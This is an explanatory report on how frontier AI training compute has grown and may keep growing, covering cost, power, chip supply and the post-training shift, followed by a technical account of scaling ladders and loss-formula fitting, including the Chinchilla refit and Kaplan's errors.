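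For frontier models (the ten largest at any time), by contrast, a curve with a change in growth rate fit better than a simple exponential. Even with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master excluded, it scored 202 against the exponential's 222 (lower is better), and it did better in every resample. The rate changed around the beginning of 2018, and compute then grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. A curve that also included a jump in level fit almost as well, scoring 203, and put the later growth at a factor of 4.8 a year.

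Epoch AI's current table suggests why the data can't distinguish between these two descriptions. The compute of the largest entry grew only 3.3-fold in the three years from GNMT (6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP) to Nvidia's Megatron-BERT (2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) in September 2019. It then grew 5.6-fold a year until Grok 4 in July 2025. That looks more like a pause of a few years than a lasting drop in the growth rate, though it depends on the doubtful figure for GNMT. Either way, it is poor evidence for a separate era with its own growth rate.

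### Subsets, start dates and endpoints

The growth rates in Epoch AI's 2024 report range from about 3 to nearly 10 times a year, although all of them come from the same database:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 times | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
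| Frontier | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 times | 5.9 to 8.0 |
| Frontier, without the two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Frontier, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

Training compute for language models grew so quickly at first mostly because they were catching up. In 2017 they used little compute compared with the largest systems in other fields, so their compute could grow faster than the frontier until they reached it, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. After that, the largest language models were the frontier, and their growth slowed to about 5 times a year. Projecting the earlier rate of 9.5 times a year forward would have overestimated later growth, because that rate reflected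 a one-time change in priorities.

Epoch AI summarized its results as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. As a check, it started from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and projected the largest run at the time of GPT-4's release. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 5 times a year gives 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the estimate for GPT-4 lies between them. This is a weak test, since GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the growth rate. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had to choose between 3.2 times a year, the rate for notable models, and 6.9, the rate for frontier models. The resulting forecasts are 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. GPT-4 lies between these too, but they differ by almost a factor of nine after less than three years.

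Estimates for recent years agree more closely. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5 times a year for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. In the 2024 report, the training compute of top models grew about 5 times a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about 7 times a year at Meta, with wide intervals. Epoch AI built its database from the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues had collected, so the successive analyses share many of the same models and compute estimates and do not independently confirm one another.

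Growth rates calculated from just two models are easy to check but unstable. AlexNet took 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in September 2012 and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in March 2023. Compute therefore rose 45 million times in 10.5 years, and

(4.5 × 10<sup>7</sup>)<sup>1/10.5</sup> ≈ 5.4 times a year.

Grok 4 (July 2025) took 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, 24 times as much as GPT-4 took 2.3 years earlier, which implies growth of 3.9 times a year. This comparison is too uncertain to show that growth slowed after GPT-4. An error of a factor of three in the ratio, in either direction, is well within the uncertainty of the Grok 4 estimate and would put the rate anywhere from 2.4 to 6.3 times a year. The same error in the longer comparison would only put its rate between 4.9 and 6.0.

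The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting model. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 per year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, but the factor is 6.8 if the starting point is Turing-NLG, a Microsoft language model published three and a half months before GPT-3. GPT-3 was exceptionally large for its time and Turing-NLG was not, so starting from GPT-3 understates the growth of the frontier and starting from Turing-NLG overstates it. A regression on many models reduces this problem, although models at the beginning or end of the period still influence the result more than those in the middle.

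### Growth since mid-2025

The trend is observed up to mid-2025, partly from rough estimates, and mostly assumed after that. The newest model in Epoch AI's regression dates from September 2025, and no later run has replaced Grok 4 as the largest known. The dashboard describes growth "since 2020", but its data appear to end in the second half of 2025. It puts the total increase among the five largest models at about 10,000 times, which would take 5.7 years from the beginning of 2020 at 5 times a year. By November 2026, the same rate would have produced an increase of about 60,000 times.

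If the largest training run had kept growing 5 times a year from Grok 4, it would now be about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. At 4 times a year, it would be 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The only public figures to compare with these are guesses. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos from the company's likely number of chips. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another post on LessWrong, gives the same figure for "probably Mythos 5", so the two estimates may not be independent. A run of that size would have matched the trend in about February 2026 and would be well below it by December. Neither guess is precise enough to show whether growth has slowed.

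The number of known very large models has fallen short of expectations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, and about 10 in a conservative scenario. The regression data contain three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's separate list of large models also includes Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The projection covered only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, so the shortfall could mean either that developers trained fewer very large models than expected or that they disclosed less about them.

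There were signs of slower growth before developers began disclosing less. According to Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6 times a year. The largest runs grew about 5 times a year over that period, but the largest models were not always the best. The trend in the largest runs can therefore continue while compute grows much more slowly for the models people use. Epoch AI expected the faster growth to return, though perhaps not for long. Its analyst Josh You was more cautious about pretraining. In Transformer's late-2025 news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he said he expected no new pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP until 2027. If the guesses about Mythos are right, and most of its compute went into pretraining, that forecast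 was too pessimistic.

Companies' total computing power has kept growing fast enough to make larger training runs possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures also include compute used for experiments and for serving users, so a company could quadruple its capacity without enlarging its largest training run.

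## What drives the growth and whether it can continue

Developers can enlarge a training run by using more chips, running them for longer or switching to faster chips. Epoch AI measured all three for 63 frontier models released since 2018, leaving out models fine-tuned from an existing one, and fitted an exponential to each quantity:

| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
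| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17 times | 3.74 to 4.62 |

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated using logarithms. Among the ten largest models at any time, additional chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Among the five largest, additional chips account for 48%.

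The three growth rates multiply to 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 = 3.65, which is less than 4.17 because of missing data. Many developers disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse, so each rate is fitted to a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three values and multiplied those values before fitting, it got 4.27 times a year, statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. Rising utilization could also contribute, though it isn't needed to explain the difference. It grew about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models with a known value, which would raise the product from 3.65 to 4.0.

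Both figures are below the headline rate of 5 times a year because that rate covers only language models since 2020. The three factors explain roughly fourfold annual growth, and nobody has published the same breakdown for the faster trend. A separate measurement by Epoch AI supports the hardware part of the breakdown. It found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months, which is close to the 2.4 times a year that comes from multiplying the growth in chip numbers by the growth in chip speed.

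### Cost and power

The cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the annual growth factor for training compute. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If costs keep growing at the same rate from July 2025, the largest run will cost about $2.9 billion at the end of 2026, $21 billion by mid-2028 and $75 billion by mid-2029.

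Power needs grow more slowly than compute because a longer run draws the same power for more days and newer chips perform more operations per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power capacity roughly tripled each year while computing capacity roughly quadrupled, so compute per watt grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If that holds for training clusters generally, increasing the combined number and speed of chips by a factor of 2.4 a year requires about 1.8 times as much power each year.

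### What continued growth requires

Extrapolating the trend means assuming that developers can keep obtaining enough money, power, chips and data, that they can keep lengthening runs or use more chips instead, and that they will commit enough of their compute to a single run. Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 report that runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. Starting from Grok 4, growth of 5 times a year would reach that size in about March 2029, and growth of 4 times a year in about November 2029. Even this fairly optimistic analysis therefore supports only two to three more years of growth at the current rate.

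Lack of money has not limited growth so far. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders have provided for this expansion. They committed $34.5 billion to buy systems built on Google's TPU chips, and Broadcom, which profits from the sale, guaranteed $30 billion of it. Lenders provided the remaining $4.5 billion without a guarantee and with lower priority for repayment, but charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. This suggests they were willing to rely on Anthropic's future revenue, but mostly when a more established company shared the risk.

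Revenue has since caught up with some of these plans. OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, a $2.9 billion training run would take about 7% of a year's spending. The companies that build the data centers bear more of the financial risk. Capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on outside capital.

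Power and buildings have also kept pace. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could perform around 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Those runs would total 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while a single run on the fivefold annual trend would use about 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> in December 2025. The largest site is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could perform 4.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in three months with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. A run on the trend would use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in December 2026.

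The margin shrinks after that. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so developers have already started or planned most of the sites they could use in 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Under the same assumptions, Hyperion could perform between 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 2.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in three months, less than the 2.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> that the trend projects. A developer could make up the difference by training for longer or linking several sites. OpenAI has already linked sites. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company trained it on several.

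Run length has a limit that comes from progress elsewhere. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that starts d years earlier has more time, but it is stuck with the chips and algorithms of its starting date. If these improve by a combined factor of g a year, the value of the run is proportional to

d × g<sup>−d</sup>,

which is largest when d = 1/ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35 times, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 3-times figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 6, and Epoch AI's interval for the limit is correspondingly wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

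Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, runs would reach the length beyond which extending them is no longer worthwhile around May 2027. GPT-4.5's run of 90 to 165 days could become only 1.6 to 2.9 times longer before reaching that limit. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

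There is less evidence on whether data will limit growth. If a developer divides additional compute evenly between more parameters and more tokens, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. Starting from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would use about 170 trillion tokens, and one of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP about 1,100 trillion. Developers can reduce the need for new text by repeating existing text, generating synthetic text or devoting more compute to reinforcement learning. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI named pretraining data and tasks for reinforcement learning as possible bottlenecks. Outsiders know too little about the companies' datasets to tell how close these limits are.

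Even a company with enough chips may not want to use them for one run. Epoch AI's Josh You told the publication Transformer that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2025 would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible". He estimated that the run would have needed at least 200,000 chips, but by the end of 2025, 200,000 H100s would have been only 12% of OpenAI's capacity.

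Training runs, however, compete with customers for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for tokens was growing about 10 times a year and the capacity to generate them 3 to 4 times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise found that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with nearly $700 billion of capital expenditure planned for the year. The price of renting chips rose by about 30%. Chips earn no revenue while they are tied up in a long training run, and that cost is rising. Developers could move some compute from experiments to final runs, which take only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending. But if OpenAI put all of that spending into a single run, the tenfold gain would cover just 1.4 years of growth at 5 times a year and leave no compute for experiments.

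### Chip supply and the leading labs' share

The strongest objection to extrapolating this growth far ahead is the limited supply of chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the computing power used by the largest run grows 5 times a year, its share of the new supply has to double every year. Its share of all installed chips soon has to double every year too, because most installed chips are recent when sales grow this fast.

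A rough calculation shows how long that could last. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, and that capacity has been growing by a factor of about 2.6 a year. At that rate, there would be the equivalent of around 42 million H100s at the end of 2026. A training run on the fivefold trend would then need about 1.5 million of them for three months, or 4% of the total. That share would double each year and pass 100% during 2031. A developer controlling 15% of the world's compute would need to commit all of it to the run by the end of 2028. Training with 8-bit numbers halves the number of chips needed, but postpones each date by only one year.

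The growth rate of supply could change. Supply grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments, however, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, rather than production of the processors themselves. More packaging and memory plants could raise output, but they take time to build.

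Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world total for a while because they still use a minority of it. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and social media recommendation and advertising systems. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.6 times a year, they reach 80% in a little over three years.

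Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, from only $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's has grown threefold a year, which suggests that both companies are expanding faster than the supply of compute. Their computing capacity should grow faster than their spending when chips become cheaper, and more slowly when the price of renting them rises, as it did in 2026. Either way, both companies are increasing their compute by more than 2.5 times a year only by taking a larger share of what the industry produces.

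Once that room is gone, the largest developers can grow only as fast as the industry. Cloud companies' capital expenditure has been rising about 70% a year, and performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year. Together these give 2.5-fold annual growth in new capacity, which matches the measured rate. Fourfold growth would require expenditure to rise 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI suggests expenditure could reach $1 trillion in 2027, and two years of 2.7-fold growth would then bring it to about $7 trillion, or around 7% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. A slowdown in compute growth would not stop progress, since the stock of chips would keep growing even if expenditure stayed flat, and developers could still improve their methods.

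### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

The largest run can also stop growing because a developer finds a better use for its compute. OpenAI's usual hundredfold increase per generation would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, some 30 times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But the lower of Epoch AI's two figures for GPT-4.5 is almost equal to its GPT-5 estimate, so the conclusion depends on the higher one, 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That figure matches the common view that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

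Epoch AI explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways of training reasoning models that made additional post-training much more useful. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match a model that used to take $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

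OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable training tasks, which take time to prepare. With Anthropic ahead in coding, OpenAI chose to do as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and release it sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

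A competing explanation is that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. But tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used eight Llama 3 models to relate pretraining compute to benchmark scores, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its compute would predict. This suggests that pretraining still worked about as well as before but had become the more expensive way to improve a model.

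The saving was largely a one-time gain. When post-training takes 1% of the compute, a developer can triple it and barely change the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1%, it would match a fixed amount of pretraining in about eight months. At that point, tripling post-training would double the total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there is no public compute figure to check the forecast against.

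### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that costs, chip supply and engineering difficulties made OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time unsustainable. They were right that this rate would not last, but growth remained fast. When the paper came out, Google's FLAN 137B had used the most training compute of any model in Epoch AI's table, at 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Less than four years later, Grok 4 used 250 times as much, which is growth of 4.2 times a year.

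Rahman and colleagues forecast that, with growth of 4 times a year, the largest models would pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2024. The first known model to do so, Grok 3, appeared in February 2025, seven weeks late. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, close to the 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> expected for that month from growth of 4 times a year since GPT-4. Simple extrapolation of the largest run's size worked well over one or two years.

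Predicting the number of large models has been harder. In 2025, Epoch AI projected 10 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, or about 80 in an aggressive scenario. It extrapolated the largest run from investment, chip prices and run length, then estimated how many notable models there would be and drew their sizes from the historical distribution of compute relative to the largest run. With a month left before 2027, the count is four, including the speculative entry for Claude Opus 4, or six with the guesses for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud.

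The count of six is below even the conservative scenario's 10, but the comparison is nearly uninformative because of secrecy. Epoch AI assumed that the number of notable models with a compute estimate would keep growing 18% a year. In 2023, 44 of 70 notable base models had an estimate. Most of the leading closed models of 2026 have none, so the count excludes them however large they are.

Many of them could easily be over the threshold. About 32,000 H100s can perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three months at 40% utilization, and OpenAI had more than 50 times that capacity at the end of 2025. A count of six therefore can't refute the projection, although a count above 30 would have supported it. Any forecast of the largest run will have the same problem as long as companies withhold the figures, because outsiders could miss either a continuation of the trend or its end.

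## Predicting the loss of a large run from a ladder of small ones

A scaling ladder is a series of small models of increasing size, called rungs, that a developer trains with one recipe to predict the result of a much larger target run. The developer measures each rung's loss, fits a formula that relates loss to scale, and uses it to calculate the loss at the target's scale. This works only if the target follows the same formula as the rungs. Developers can't check this in advance, so most of the effort in building a ladder goes into making it likely.

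### Building a ladder

The developer first fixes the recipe, because if the data or architecture differed between rungs, the developer could not tell how much of a fall in loss came from scale. Delphi, a public ladder that the open research project Marin released in 2026, uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and a single set of rules that turns a compute budget into a model configuration, according to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of its rungs.

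The next step is to choose model sizes and token counts. The simplest ladder trains every model with the same number of tokens per parameter as the target run. Compute then grows with the square of model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters takes 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to train, one with a billion takes 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, and one with 10 billion takes 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

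Such a ladder can predict a target with the same ratio, but it can't show which ratio is best. To find the best ratio, the developer trains models of several sizes with the same compute, giving the larger ones fewer tokens. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest are trained on too little text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found this size for nine compute budgets between 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and extrapolated it to larger budgets. Delphi contains similar groups of models. One of its models has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, which is an inefficient use of 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but helps show how loss rises above the best size.

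After training the rungs, the developer fits the formula to all but the largest rungs and checks how well it predicts the ones left out. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends this test, along with repeating runs using different random starting values (seeds) to show how much of a difference is due to chance. If the errors drift in one direction as the rungs get larger, the slope or the floor of the curve is changing and the extrapolation will be wrong. Delphi held out seven runs: three seeds at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, three at 10<sup>22</sup> and one at 10<sup>23</sup>.

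If the formula passes, the developer can refit it to all the rungs and calculate the target's loss. But a test on a held-out rung ten times as large as the others is weak evidence about a target a thousand times as large.

### Settings that change with scale

Some settings cannot stay the same on every rung. The most important are the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, and the batch size, the number of tokens each step processes. Their best values depend on model size and run length. Badly chosen settings raise a rung's loss. If they raise it more on small rungs than on large ones, the fitted line becomes too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

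Small models are also the hardest to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 configurations at each size, and an imprecise one with 64. They needed 256 to predict the loss of the larger models accurately. Few developers search that thoroughly, which may explain why earlier surveys found ladders of models below 100 million parameters unreliable.

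The search is affordable because small runs are so cheap. With a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, one run with a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million or about 65,000 with 4 million. How much the extra trials help depends on how many settings really matter. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to

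M<sup>−2/γ</sup>,

where M is the number of random trials and γ is the effective number of settings. If γ is 4, ten times as many trials reduce the gap about threefold. If γ is 1, as they found for their largest models, the same increase reduces it a hundredfold.

Nobody can afford hundreds of trials at the scale of the target, so the developer needs a rule for carrying settings up from smaller runs. The best-known rule is μP (maximal update parametrization), which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It addresses the problem that a learning rate that suits a narrow network can make a wider one unstable. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by the layer's parameters and adds up the results. Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, however many parameters there are. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so in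 a layer twice as wide, one step shifts the output about twice as far.

μP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width and rescales the initial parameters and the output layer to match. A training step then changes the network's internal values by about the same amount at any width. A developer can tune a model of width 512 and train one of width 8,192 with a sixteenth of the learning rate in its hidden layers, without a new search.

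The original rule covers width, and developers have added others for depth and length of training. Delphi multiplies the learning rate by (T<sub>0</sub>/T)<sup>0.3</sup>, where T is the number of training tokens and T<sub>0</sub> is 2.5 billion. For its largest run, on 600 billion tokens, this factor lowers the learning rate about fivefold. Developers can instead find the best learning rate and batch size at several small scales and fit power laws to those values. Lourie and colleagues report that many of these methods work reasonably well, probably because large models tolerate imperfect settings.

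A developer can also check the target run against the smaller ones during training, long before the final loss is known. In a well-configured family of models, the loss curves of different sizes lie on top of one another after rescaling. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma et al., 2026) found that a departure from the common curve is a sensitive early sign that something has gone wrong.

### The loss formula and how to fit it

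The formula that most developers use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>.

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the developer estimates from the rungs:

- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- A and α describe the loss due to limited model size. A sets how large this term is, and α how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
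- B and β do the same for limited training data.

If α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the second term by 2<sup>−0.34</sup>, or 0.79, and leaves the third unchanged. Once the second term is small, a larger model helps little without more data. The best division of a fixed compute budget balances the two terms. If C = 6 × N × D, the best model size grows as C<sup>β/(α+β)</sup>. When α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow with the square root of compute.

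The fitting procedure searches for the five constants that minimize the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss, which squares small differences but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that one failed run can't dominate the result. Because the search can settle on constants that are better than nearby values but not the best overall, they started it from a grid of 4,500 initial guesses and kept the best result.

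The formula suits training runs that use each text once. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it only to such runs, and it counts repeated tokens the same as new ones. It also predicts that a larger model always has a lower loss, but a large model trained for many passes over a small dataset can memorize it and get worse at predicting new text. Developers who run short of data therefore need a different formula.

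### Chinchilla under two sets of constants

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, fitted the formula to over 400 models and then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula with their published constants gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/(1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce these constants. The original losses were not public, so they recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. They dropped five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and fitted the same formula to the rest. The table compares the two fits.

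| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's loss due to limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla's loss due to limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| With 10 times the parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
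| With 100 times the parameters and tokens | 1.75 | 1.85 |

For Chinchilla itself, the two predictions differ by only 2%. However, the published formula has twice as much loss from limited data, offset by a lower floor. More data reduces that loss but not the floor, so the predictions diverge as the run grows. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the published constants predict a loss slightly below 1.8172, the refitted formula's floor for any model.

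The two fits differ more on the optimal model size. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original fit gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives about 20, close to what DeepMind used. For a run of 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, roughly what the fivefold trend would reach in December 2026, the original fit with unrounded constants gives 2.5 trillion parameters and 330 trillion tokens, and the refit gives 7.5 trillion parameters and 110 trillion tokens.

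Two mistakes explain the discrepancy. DeepMind's search algorithm stopped too early because the code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values small enough to pass the algorithm's convergence test. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens because the exponent applies to such a large number.

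Early stopping also made the result look far too certain. The paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. For runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, their own fit is consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### The flawed ladder behind the first scaling laws

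The ladder that Kaplan and colleagues built in 2020 wrongly implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. The difference compounds as compute grows, so for a thousandfold increase the earlier exponents give about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as many tokens, while equal scaling gives 32 times as many of each.

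Developers followed the earlier advice for two years. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, the same number as the smaller GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla was a test of the new advice, trained with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. The formula with its published constants predicts that the smaller size raises the loss by 0.03 and the additional data lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla performed better, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This confirmed that models had been too large for their data, but two runs at that scale could not show that 20 tokens per parameter was the exact optimum.

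Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all models and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. Those losses were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Most of the models in Kaplan and colleagues' ladder were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

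Later work found other causes. Pearce and Song traced much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the embedding table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The omission matters mostly for small models. A network with 8 layers of width 512 has about 25 million parameters in its layers and another 26 million in a table for 50,000 tokens, so leaving out the table halves its apparent size. For GPT-3, the table is less than 1% of the total. Model size therefore seems to grow faster along the ladder than it does, which inflates the exponent.

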